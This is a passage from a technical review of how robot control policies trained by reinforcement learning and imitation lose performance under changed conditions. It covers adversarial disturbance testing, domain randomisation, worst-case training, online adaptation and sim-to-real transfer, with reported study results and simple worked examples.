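In simulation, policies often lose half or more of their performance when conditions change, although the loss depends heavily on the robot and the kind of change. The worst case can be much worse than the average. In one experiment, random pushes never knocked over a simulated walking robot in 1,000 trials, but a program that had learned to time and aim its pushes knocked it over every time using no more force.

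### Early simulation studies

For years, researchers usually judged an algorithm by its return in the training environment. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained 50 policies per task with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, then tested them after changing the mass of the robot's torso, the friction, or both. Returns fell considerably when the friction differed from its training value, but the paper shows the size of the drop only in graphs. The team left a simulated swimmer out of these tests because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it, presumably since it can't fall over.

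*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between interpolation, where the physical parameters in the test are similar to those in training, and extrapolation, where they are not. On one simulated task, policies trained with PPO succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes under default conditions, 95 per cent in interpolation and 39 per cent in extrapolation. On another, the rates were 86, 40 and 10 per cent, so policies can fail often even in interpolation. Results also varied between training runs, and the 39 per cent is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

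Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds of change separately on five simulated tasks. For each setting, they trained 12 policies from different random seeds and ran each for 20 test episodes. The table shows the average return of PPO policies trained without noise to control a two-legged walker. The scale is the standard deviation of the random changes, and "physics" covers the walker's mass, the wind, friction and gravity.

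| What changed in the test | Scale 0 | Scale 0.2 | Scale 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in the observations | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| Noise in the actions | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| New physics at every step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| New physics in every episode | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |

At the largest scale, noise in the observations or actions reduced the walker's return by three quarters, while changes in physics reduced it by about a third. A scale of 0.4 means something different for a sensor than for gravity, so this doesn't prove that physics matters less. The physics averages also include many mild changes. With normally distributed parameters, half of all draws at scale 0.4 lie within about 0.27 of the training value.

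Zhao and colleagues then compared seven variants of PPO. Across the five tasks and four kinds of change, 18 of 20 correlations between training return and return in the altered tests were negative, so variants that did better in training tended to do worse in the tests. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only three of the 20 correlations were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which with seven variants requires a correlation stronger than about 0.75 in size. The 20 correlations also aren't independent, because the four for each task share the same training returns.

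### Larger changes, delays and combinations

Later benchmarks cover more algorithms and more kinds of change. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 designed to be robust, in 220 altered settings that involved walking, handling objects, navigation and vehicle control. The researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies, and ran 20 episodes per setting. They converted the returns to a common scale on which 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a strong reference policy.

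They also sorted the settings into four levels. For the simulated walking and hopping robots, the mildest level changed gravity, the robot's build or its motor strength by 10 per cent, and the harshest by 40 per cent. Both groups of algorithms scored lower at each harsher level. The robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the mildest level, and their lead was smallest at the harshest, at 5.1 points.

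In a separate test, Chen and colleagues combined several changes on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They varied friction, mass and motor strength, added pushes and motor noise, and delayed each action by one or two control steps. They tested the strongest algorithm that learns by interacting with a simulator and the strongest that learns from a fixed dataset. The delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, although a control step lasts only 8 milliseconds. The changes in physics caused an even larger drop. The combination lowered scores more than any of the changes alone and left both algorithms below half their normal score.

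Delay has a large effect, but only one of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list for comparison tested it. An engineer who tests a hopping robot's policy with different masses and floors, but never with delayed commands, could miss one of its main weaknesses.

The two algorithms also fell below half their normal score in a combined test on a simulated arm that pushes an object. This result is less alarming because the masses of the arm's parts ranged from 3 per cent of normal to 32 times normal, and no robot in ordinary use would meet such changes.

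How large a failure appears also depends on what is measured. In another experiment, a simulated Franka arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside its training range. A policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in nearly every episode, but in every episode it strained its joints against their limits more than the total allowed. Similarly, the two policies with the highest returns on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid survived only about a quarter of their 20-second episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

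### Searching for the worst case

All these tests use changes that the researchers chose in advance or drew at random. Shi and colleagues instead trained a second policy, called the adversary, to make the four-legged ANYmal fall. The adversary receives the same inputs as the walking policy and chooses a disturbance at every step. Its reward at each step is roughly

−1 if the robot is still up, plus bonuses for a tilted body, a shaking body and overloaded motors.

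The adversary therefore gets the most reward by making the robot fall quickly, and the bonuses guide its learning before it has caused any falls. Without further constraints, such an adversary tends to jump between the strongest disturbances in opposite directions. Real sensor errors change more gradually, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps the disturbances smooth.

They began with the simpler of their two ANYmal policies, the blind one with 48 inputs. The robot walked across flat simulated ground at 0.4 metres per second, and the adversary could push its body with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons sideways. For comparison, they ran four standard tests within the same limits:

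- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary caused one every time.

People also found the weakness hard to discover. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock over the same simulated robot. Each had five minutes with a joystick, and could apply the same pushes and change the robot's sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their successful attacks took 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes a second, without access to the joint readings, needed 1.4 seconds.

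This policy had trained without random pushes, which might have made it fragile. In a further experiment, a similar policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned adversary limited to 100 newtons could still make it fall.

### A small error at the wrong moment

The second policy was much harder to defeat. It had controlled a robot in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, and failures in the field were rare. This time the adversary had three means of disturbing the robot:

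| Disturbance | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Changes to the commanded motion | 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways, 0.5 radians per second in turning |
| Errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3 degrees about each axis |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second step. Within these limits, no kind of disturbance made the robot fall when tested alone, but every combination of two did, as did all three together.

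Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on a physical ANYmal, using only the commands and the orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce precise forces outside the simulator. As the simulator had predicted, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but kept walking with errors of up to 2 degrees. They stopped the 3-degree test just before the robot hit the ground.

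An error of 3 degrees is realistic. When the researchers compared the robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. In ordinary use, however, the sequence of errors isn't optimised to make the robot fall. The experiment shows that errors of a realistic size can make it fall, but doesn't measure how often they will.

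The researchers then trained the policy further in simulation, with the adversary replacing the usual random disturbances 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards, newly trained adversaries could no longer make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The physical robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator disturbed it further. The extra training had little effect on how well the policy followed the commanded speed. On four kinds of simulated terrain, the average error changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

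A failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is safe. In an earlier experiment with the simpler policy, the researchers let the adversary push the robot from only one side, then retrained the robot against those pushes. When they allowed pushes from both sides, a new adversary soon made the robot fall, mostly by pushing from the side left out of the retraining. Each search also tends to settle on one kind of attack and can miss others.

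The method can measure how robust a policy is as well as show whether it fails. Shi and colleagues gradually lowered the limit on an adversary's force until the robot stayed upright. The lowest limit at which the robot still fell is a safety margin, at least against that adversary, and engineers can compare it between policies and terrains.

### What a clean test record shows

There is a simple formula for how much one can conclude when a policy passes every trial. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

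(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and the approximation works well when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Twenty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in seven. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 seconds each, these trials take a week of continuous running, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a physical robot. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

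The bound applies only to the distribution from which the trials came. If a robot completes 1,000 trials of one of the standard push tests without falling, such pushes probably make it fall less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But the pushes in these tests stay constant or change every two seconds, so they can't reproduce the adversary's attacks, which change at every step. Running more of the same trials wouldn't have revealed the weakness.

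In use, a robot may meet both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of the pucks a robot arm is given are like those in its tests, and the other 5 per cent are so heavy that it always fails. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 per cent, however many trials it completes without failure using the lighter pucks. More of those trials would only make the estimate for lighter pucks more precise.

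The trials must also be independent. If a simulator contains no randomness, running the same policy twice from the same starting state counts as one trial. When the test is of a training method, each training run counts as one observation. Zhao and colleagues ran 240 test episodes per condition, but these came from 12 trained policies. If one policy in ten is fragile, there is more than a one-in-four chance that a set of 12 will include no fragile policies.

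Shi and colleagues' adversary succeeded every time, but that doesn't mean the robot will fall often, because the attack may almost never occur by chance. An engineer needs random trials to estimate how often a policy fails under specified conditions, a worst-case search to look for dangerous conditions, and some idea of which conditions the robot will meet.

### Is the problem peculiar to model-free learning?

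Model-based methods also fail when conditions change. For the balancing robot in the previous section, a planner that assumes b = 1, where b is the strength of an action's effect, would choose u = −1.2x to remove the whole error in one step. Until an engineer corrects the planner's value of b, the planner acts as a fixed policy with a gain of 1.2, and the robot becomes unstable once b rises above 1.83.

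In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) tested PPO and several model-based methods on the same simulated tasks. They varied parameters such as mass and length within a set range during training, then tested with values moderately or extremely far outside it. The table shows average returns over five training runs, in the order training, moderate change and extreme change. One planner used a single learned model, and the other used an ensemble of models that make separate predictions.

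| Task | PPO | Planner, single model | Planner, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 200, 199, 188 | 177, 125, 106 | 194, 171, 143 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,043, 808, 574 | 1,561, 1,027, 687 | 4,347, 2,020, 1,422 |
| HalfCheetah with a disabled motor | 2,060, 1,224, 782 | 1,005, 870, 577 | 1,847, 1,917, 1,228 |
| Ant | 212, 149, 117 | 646, 520, 386 | 1,183, 1,075, 857 |
| Humanoid | 7,686, 3,761, 2,752 | 1,120, 1,004, 1,156 | 1,340, 759, 810 |

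Neither PPO nor the planners were consistently more robust. Under extreme changes to the cart-pole, PPO lost 6 per cent of its return, while the two planners lost 40 and 26 per cent. On HalfCheetah, PPO lost 72 per cent and the planners lost 56 and 67 per cent, but PPO's returns varied so much between runs that this difference isn't reliable. On the humanoid, PPO lost almost two thirds of its return, but its return was still more than twice that of either planner.

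Lee and colleagues attribute the planners' losses to inaccurate predictions. On the cart-pole, even a minimal change in the pole's mass made the model's next-step predictions inaccurate, and the planner then chose poor actions. On HalfCheetah, the ensemble's predictions quickly became unreliable outside the training range of masses.

The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between model-free and model-based learning, because Lee and colleagues gave the planners the reward function, while PPO had to learn from the rewards it received. The methods also started from very different returns, so comparing their percentage losses can be misleading. The results still show that learning a model doesn't guarantee robustness.

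Some model-based methods don't plan while the robot is running. PILCO, for example, learns a probabilistic model and uses its predictions to train a fixed policy. In *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021) trained PILCO pendulum policies without disturbances, then added sensor noise and changed the physical parameters. For a version with safety constraints, the median return fell from −166 with no disturbance to −186 at a moderate level and −538 at the highest. Violations of the safety limits rose from 8 to 25.

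The team also tried forcing the model to assume a minimum amount of noise, which made the training more cautious. With a well-chosen minimum, the return at the highest disturbance level improved to −420, still far below normal. The clearest benefit was that training no longer failed for some random seeds, which cut the standard deviation of the return without disturbances from 1,736 to 26. The study didn't include a model-free method, so it can't show which approach copes better.

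### Policies trained by imitation

Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action policy, π0.5, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They tested it in simulation under eight kinds of change, each at up to four levels. The physical robot's normal command delay, according to its records, was 83 milliseconds. This matched the second level of delay in the simulation, so the higher levels exceeded what had been recorded on the hardware.

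At the highest level, the policy kept 95 per cent of its normal score when gravity changed but only 33 per cent when the camera image was blurred. The size of the change in the image poorly predicted the drop in score. Changing the brightness altered the image about seven times as much as blurring it did, but barely lowered the score.

These scores measure how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the robot succeeded. A robot that inserted the battery with a different movement would score badly, while one that dropped the battery but continued the right movement could score well. The scores may therefore understate the effect of physical changes such as altered gravity.

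Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, tested Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on demonstrations from many physical robots, in an industrial simulation. Most reinforcement learning policies move the other way, from simulation to the real world. Octo's performance dropped markedly, although the tasks and images differed only slightly from its training data. Kube and colleagues attribute the drop to limits in how well Octo recognises unfamiliar scenes and connects instructions to images.

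These tests can't show whether imitation makes policies sensitive to images and reinforcement learning makes them sensitive to physics, because the robots also had different sensors. The simulated hopping robot lost most of its score to changes in physics and delays, but it had no camera, so blur couldn't affect it. The arms that Dai and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did use cameras, and most of them missed nearly every target after someone moved the camera by 20 centimetres. To separate the effect of the training method from that of the sensors, researchers would have to train the same robot both ways, with the same inputs, and test it under the same changes.

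## Which training methods widen the range of conditions, and at what cost?

Engineers can widen the range of conditions a policy handles by training it in varied simulations, training it against an adversary, giving it a way to estimate its surroundings, or continuing to train it on the physical robot. These methods often work, but some make the robot perform worse under normal conditions and others make the policy harder to interpret.

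### What a single gain can cover

The balancing robot has a limit that no amount of training removes. Its next error is 1.2x + bu, where b is the strength of an action's effect, and the policy u = −kx is stable only while bk lies between 0.2 and 2.2. A gain that works for a whole range of b therefore has to satisfy

0.2 / smallest b < k < 2.2 / largest b

which is possible only if the largest b is less than 11 times the smallest. If b can be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.8, for example, the gain has to be above 1.33 for the smallest value and below 1.22 for the largest, so no gain works for both.

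Theoretical work on randomised training usually assumes that a single policy can handle all the sampled conditions. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) look for the gain with the lowest average cost over a set of sampled linear systems. They assume that at least one gain stabilises all of these systems, and note that this is true if the systems are similar enough. Their algorithm has to start from such a gain, and then takes steps small enough to keep every sampled system stable. The guarantee doesn't extend to systems outside the sample.

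### Training for the average

Domain randomisation maximises the expected return J(π, ξ), averaged over a distribution of conditions ξ that the designer chooses, so it relies on that distribution including the real conditions.

Suppose the balancing robot trains with b = 1 in 90 per cent of episodes and with b = 0.3, a heavy load, in the rest. Let the cost of an episode be the sum of the squared errors, starting from an error of 1. This sum is 1/(1 − f²), where f = 1.2 − bk. The best gain depends on what the designer wants to minimise:

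| Cost to minimise | Gain | Cost at b = 1 | Cost at b = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At b = 1 only | 1.20 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| On average | 1.37 | 1.03 | 2.65 |
| In the worse of the two settings | 1.85 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

Training for average performance barely worsens performance under normal conditions, but it improves performance with the heavy load only moderately. It would help even less if heavy loads were rarer.

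In this example, both settings are solvable. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues point out in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) that the average cost is infinite if the controller fails to stabilise even one group of systems with a nonzero probability, so a controller that minimises the average must stabilise practically all of them. Most robot training lacks this safeguard, because an episode ends soon after a fall and the lost reward is finite. Training can then produce a policy that fails with heavy loads in exchange for slightly better performance with light ones.

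Researchers choose how widely to vary the training conditions by trial and error. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot. They tried three ranges for friction, mass and other parameters, and measured how far the robot's forward speed was from the command. With friction and mass within 20 per cent of normal, the error was 0.35 metres per second. It fell to 0.20 with a range of 40 per cent and rose to 0.27 with 60 per cent. They attribute the rise to over-cautious behaviour, which makes sense because a policy that has to survive very slippery floors may walk carefully on every floor. They trained in one simulator and tested in another, so even the normal test involved a change of physics, which helps explain the poor result for the narrow range.

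The number of sampled settings matters too. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a four-legged Unitree Go1, one trained with 128 randomised simulations running in parallel and the other with 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained with 128 was less stable and earned much less reward on the physical robot.

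Automatic domain randomisation starts training with a narrow range of conditions, tests the policy at the edges, and widens the range whenever the policy succeeds there. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. For the balancing robot, a range that starts at b = 1 and grows equally in both directions would stop before it reached 0.17 to 1.83, where the only gain that still works is about 1.2. Widening the range this way avoids filling the training with unsolvable settings. However, the final range depends on what the policy can learn, not on what the robot will meet, and the designer still has to list the parameters to vary. GoFlow, the method of Curtis and colleagues, learns the whole distribution instead of only its edges, but the designer has to list the parameters for it too.

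### Training for the worst case

Robust training replaces the average with the worst setting. It looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over ξ of J(π, ξ)

With this method, a rare setting counts as much as a common one, so training can't sacrifice performance on heavy loads just because they seldom occur. Performance in other settings is lower as a result, as in the last row of the balancing table.

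Searching through every ξ is impractical, and Pinto and colleagues consider it infeasible even to list all the ways training and use might differ. They instead treat any difference as an extra force. For instance, more friction acts like a force at the contact point that opposes the motion. They train an adversary to apply forces that reduce the robot's return. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy, because a robot trained against an unchanging adversary could learn to withstand only the forces that adversary applies.

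In simulations under normal conditions, the best adversarially trained policies earned about 7 to 8 per cent more reward than ordinary ones on HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker, and only about 1 per cent less on a hopper and a swimmer. The adversarially trained policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction, although the adversary had applied only forces during training.

The designer still has to decide where the adversary can push and how hard. With b = 1 and actions limited to between −1 and 1, the balancing robot can stop errors of up to 5 from growing. An adversary that can add 0.5 to the error at each step reduces this to 2.5. One that can add 1 cancels the robot's strongest action, so the robot can't recover from any error and has nothing useful to learn. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very strong forces make training unstable and can make the task impossible.

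Fujinami and colleagues mathematically compare worst-case training with training for average performance (domain randomisation), for a linear system whose parameters an engineer estimates from experiments. The worst-case controller minimises the largest performance gap between itself and the best controller for each possible system. It does better with few experiments because it needs only a rough estimate to stabilise the system. With many experiments, domain randomisation improves at the best possible rate, while their bound for the worst-case controller is looser. They recommend drawing training settings uniformly from the parameter values still consistent with the data, so the range shrinks as the engineer learns more. However, the result applies to a machine with fixed, unknown parameters, and a robot that will carry many different loads will always need a wide range.

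### Disturbances that no parameter describes

Treating a changed parameter as a force also explains what ordinary randomisation misses. If b changes from 1 to 1.5, the balancing robot's next error changes by 0.5u, exactly as if something had pushed the robot in proportion to its action. Cha and colleagues derive the same equivalence for a robot with joints, where changing masses, friction or motor properties in a simulator is equivalent to adding torques that depend on the robot's state. But the simulator's equations restrict which torques can arise this way. For example, if the simulator treats the joints as rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make them springy.

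A small neural network therefore generates the extra torques. It turns the robot's current state into disturbances of up to 50 newton metres at the joints and 80 newtons on the body. The network is never trained. Its weights are randomized at the start of each episode to produce many different relationships between the robot's state and the disturbance, including ones that the simulator's parameters can't produce. Half of the simulated robots train without disturbances so that the policy also learns a normal gait.

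The comparison included policies trained with randomised parameters and others trained with random torques that don't depend on the robot's state. The table shows the simulated tests. The first three rows cover three training runs per method.

| Test | Randomised parameters | Random torques | Random networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed with normal joints (command: 0.8 m/s) | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
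| Speed with springy joints (command: 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Falls on soft, rough ground with altered feet | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Success within the randomised range | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success with ranges 10% wider | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

The fourth row is the most striking because the policies trained with random networks did better than policies trained on that row's parameter ranges, despite never having trained on those ranges themselves. The springy joints are a less fair test because the policies with randomised parameters already walked at only about half the commanded speed with normal joints. A better-tuned baseline might not have failed so completely.

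On the physical robot, all three methods worked on the laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then fitted different feet, each 3 kg heavier, added batteries to the body, and had the robot walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with randomised parameters fell. Some policies trained with random torques finished, while others fell or veered off course. All the policies trained with random networks finished. Because the feet, batteries and mat were all introduced together, it is unclear from this test which change caused the falls.

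Random networks make training less dependent on a list of variations, but the designer still chooses the largest torque, and extra torques don't reproduce every fault. Cha and colleagues separately randomised the delay between command and movement, by up to 10 milliseconds, for all three methods.

### Do the algorithm and its settings matter?

Changing the training algorithm or its settings would be cheaper than redesigning the simulator. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*, trained 9,600 policies on four simulated tasks. They used PPO, SAC and two other actor-critic methods, A2C and DDPG, with 100 combinations of settings for each. They trained each policy in one of two simulators, MuJoCo or PyBullet, tested it in the other, and recorded the gap

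return in the training simulator − return in the test simulator.

A statistical model then learned to predict the gap from the settings. Its predictions were explained with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the settings. A setting's share is the average change in the predicted gap when that setting is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the settings could be added.

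Policies trained with higher learning rates, which make larger updates, or lower discount factors usually had smaller gaps. The model's best combination was A2C with a learning rate of 0.007 and a discount factor of 0.82, and its worst was SAC with 0.0001 and 0.99. It predicted gaps of −414 and 1,794, while the trained policies with the most similar settings had average gaps of −133 and 1,224, so it ranked the two correctly but overestimated the difference between them.

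This evidence doesn't justify adopting these settings, because the gap is a poor measure of quality. A policy that earns 10 in both simulators has a gap of 0, while one that earns 3,000 in training and 2,000 in the test has a gap of 1,000. Most people would choose the second. A low discount factor could easily produce policies of the first kind. At 0.82, a reward ten steps ahead counts for only 14 per cent of its value, compared with 90 per cent at 0.99, so training does little to reward preparation for later steps. Each policy was also trained for only 100,000 steps. The study shows that the settings affect transfer, but the return in the test simulator would be a better basis for choosing them.

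### Estimating the conditions from recent movement

A policy that remembers its previous step can escape the 11-to-1 limit, because it can calculate b and adjust its gain:

b = (next x − 1.2x) / u

Suppose b can again be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.8 and the robot starts with the gentle action u = −0.5x. After one step, the error is between 0.3 and 1.125 times its original size. The robot can calculate b from this change and remove the whole error in the second step with u = −1.2x/b. If b is 0.15 and the error began at 1, this second action has size 9, so the method works only if the motors are strong enough.

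The robot has to act to learn b. If u = 0, the next error is 1.2x whatever b is, and the formula divides zero by zero. Small actions also give poor estimates when the sensors are noisy. If the reading of the next error is off by 0.05, the estimate of b is off by about 0.07 for an action of size 0.7, but by 1 for an action of size 0.05. A well-balanced robot takes only small actions, so it learns almost nothing about its load.

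An outdated estimate of b can be worse than no estimate. Suppose the robot has estimated that b = 0.3, and someone then removes its load while it stands still, raising b to 1.8. At the next disturbance, the robot uses a gain of 1.2/0.3 = 4, which multiplies the error by 1.2 − 1.8 × 4 = −6. The robot could then estimate b correctly, but it may already have fallen.

Rapid motor adaptation, introduced for a four-legged robot in 2021, applies the same idea to many unknown parameters. In the first phase of training, one network compresses the true environment parameters into a short list of numbers, z, which the policy receives along with its observations. In the second phase, another network learns to predict z from recent observations and actions. The policy uses this prediction on the physical robot, where the true parameters are unknown.

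This works if the robot's recent movement reveals the parameters that matter, and if the new conditions resemble some that occurred in training. The policy also receives z directly in the first phase, so it gets no extra reward for movements that would help to estimate z.

Memory alone doesn't guarantee success either. Cha and colleagues' policies used a recurrent network that summarised past observations in 24 numbers, but the ones trained with randomised parameters still fell on the mat. Nothing in their training had resembled such soft ground.

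### Paying a policy to experiment

Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, train a separate policy to gather information. It acts for ten steps, and a network compresses what happened into a few numbers. A second policy then receives these numbers while it performs the task. The reward for the probing policy is

prediction error without the probe − prediction error with the probe

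where both errors come from models that predict the next state during the task. A probe earns a high reward if its ten steps help to predict how this particular environment behaves. The researchers also tried rewarding the probe with the return of the following task, but it learned slowly, because a good return can follow a useless probe.

They compared the method with several alternatives on two simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot hops forwards, and eight parameters vary. In the other, an arm hits a ball towards a target, and only the ball's mass and damping vary.

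| Policy | Hopper: return | Striker: distance from target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in a single setting | 414 | 1.66 m |
| Randomised training, no memory | 1,025 | 0.30 m |
| Randomised training, last ten steps as input | 1,143 | 0.26 m |
| Randomised training, recurrent memory | 917 | 0.42 m |
| Explicit estimates of the parameters | 1,033 | 1.11 m |
| Separate probe | 1,303 | 0.16 m |
| True parameters as input | 1,474 | 0.13 m |

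The probe came close to the policy that received the true parameters, especially in the striking task, where the policy gets information about the ball mainly when the arm hits it, and by then it may be too late to correct the shot. The probe's advantage is less certain in the hopping task, because the standard deviation was 173 for the probe and 156 for the policy that received its last ten steps. Recurrent memory did worse than no memory in both tasks, so a network that could in principle infer the parameters doesn't necessarily learn to.

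Explicit estimation was much less accurate when more parameters varied. In the hopping task, the mean squared error of the estimates was about 0.00001 with two varying parameters and about 0.01 with all eight.

The results in the table rely on a reset, which returns the robot and the ball to their starting positions after the probe. Without the reset, the hopping policy's return fell to 1,193, still higher than the alternatives, but the striking policy did only about as well as randomised training without memory. An engineer could let a robot arm nudge a puck and then put the puck back, but a walking robot on ice might fall during the probe. The test parameters lay mostly between the training values, so the study provides little evidence about more extreme conditions.

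Adaptation makes a policy harder to interpret. The balancing robot's estimate of b is a single number with a physical meaning, so an engineer can compare it with the actual load. Zhou and colleagues' probe for the hopping robot produces eight unlabeled numbers. Similar environments produce similar numbers, but an engineer who wants to know why the robot took a short step has to explain both the policy and the eight numbers. If the numbers are wrong, the robot may behave in a way that suits a different floor from the one it is on. Cha and colleagues' training includes a decoder that turns the 24-number summary back into physical quantities such as body speed and foot contact, so engineers could check part of the summary.

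### Learning from rewards or copying a teacher

Robots that rely on cameras often learn in two phases as well. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with the exact positions of all objects, which only a simulator can provide. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from camera images, usually with DAgger. However, the teacher's actions may depend on information that the images don't contain. For example, if the gripper hides a peg from the camera, the teacher can still move straight to it, but the student's images don't show where it is.

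The alternative is to train the camera policy on the task's reward from the start. This used to be very slow, because the network had to learn to see and to act at the same time. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) start with an existing vision network trained on a large collection of images, keep its weights fixed, and train only the rest of the policy with PPO. They compared this method, DRIFT, with two-phase training, using the same network design, inputs and total computing time. The table gives success rates in simulation and, without further training, on a physical Franka arm.

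| Task | DRIFT, simulation | DRIFT, robot | Two-phase, simulation | Two-phase, robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a peg with 2 mm clearance | 82% | 67% | 79% | 23% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99% | 77% | 94% | 30% |
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The two methods look almost equivalent in simulation, but on the robot DRIFT does far better in the two harder tasks. It also did better at lifting once the researchers replaced the cube with four unfamiliar objects, succeeding in 89 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the two-phase policy. In further simulated tests, the researchers changed the objects' mass and size, the starting positions and the camera view, and pushed the gripper. DRIFT lost about 14 per cent of its normal success rate, and the two-phase policies lost about 42 per cent.

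The robot figures come from 20 or 30 attempts with the best of three trained policies for each method, so a typical policy probably does worse. But the gap between 67 and 23 per cent is too large to be chance in 30 attempts. The cause of the gap is less certain. The hidden information can explain a lower success rate in simulation, but the difference there was small. Marangola and colleagues suggest that learning from rewards produces more robust behaviour. A policy that learns from its own attempts discovers which mistakes matter, while imitation training penalises a harmless deviation from the teacher much like one that jams the peg.

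DRIFT's success also depended heavily on the choice of vision network. One network reached 73 per cent success in the simulated peg task, close to the best network's 82 per cent, but only 3 per cent on the robot. Physical tests may therefore be needed to tell whether a vision network is suitable.

### Keeping real examples in simulated training

Further training in a simulator can make vision-language-action policies forget what real images look like. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, prevent this by keeping real examples in the training objective:

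loss = reinforcement learning loss in simulation + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the demonstrations. Before this stage, the policy learns to imitate a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations.

In tests on a physical arm that had to place objects, push cubes, and open and close a drawer, OpenVLA succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts on average when trained with 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning in simulation raised it to 64 per cent. For π0.5, the corresponding figures were 27, 46 and 66 per cent. These averages include some weak results. For example, π0.5 still pushed the correct cube in only 18 per cent of attempts. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences.

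Visual randomisation did not replace real demonstrations. In the placing task, π0.5 trained in simulation with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds succeeded in 11 per cent of real attempts, compared with 81 per cent for the combined method. When the researchers removed the real demonstrations from both stages, the success rate was 6 per cent.

By contrast, Marangola and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, and these worked fairly well on the robot. But they had matched the simulated camera and motors to the physical ones and used a fixed vision network, while Shi and colleagues allowed the objects, materials and lighting to differ. The studies suggest that simulation alone can be enough if engineers match it carefully to the robot, and that real demonstrations can compensate when they don't. The tasks and policies also differed, so only a direct comparison could confirm this.

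### Continuing to train on the robot

The most direct way to close the reality gap is to continue training on the real hardware. Trials on hardware are slow, so As and colleagues used SAC, which reuses old data. They did more than 100 training runs on three machines: a Franka arm that had to find and lift a cube, the Unitree Go1, and a small race car that had to park quickly. The policies trained in simulation solved all three tasks there but did worse on the hardware. The arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car drove past its parking spot.

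Simply continuing to train a policy on the robot can make the policy worse. The critic learned its estimates in the simulator, and it overestimates the value of some actions on the robot. The actor shifts towards those actions, which take the robot into states that the critic has hardly seen. The critic's estimates are even less reliable there, so the next update is even worse. Earlier researchers called this a "downward spiral", and As and colleagues use the same term.

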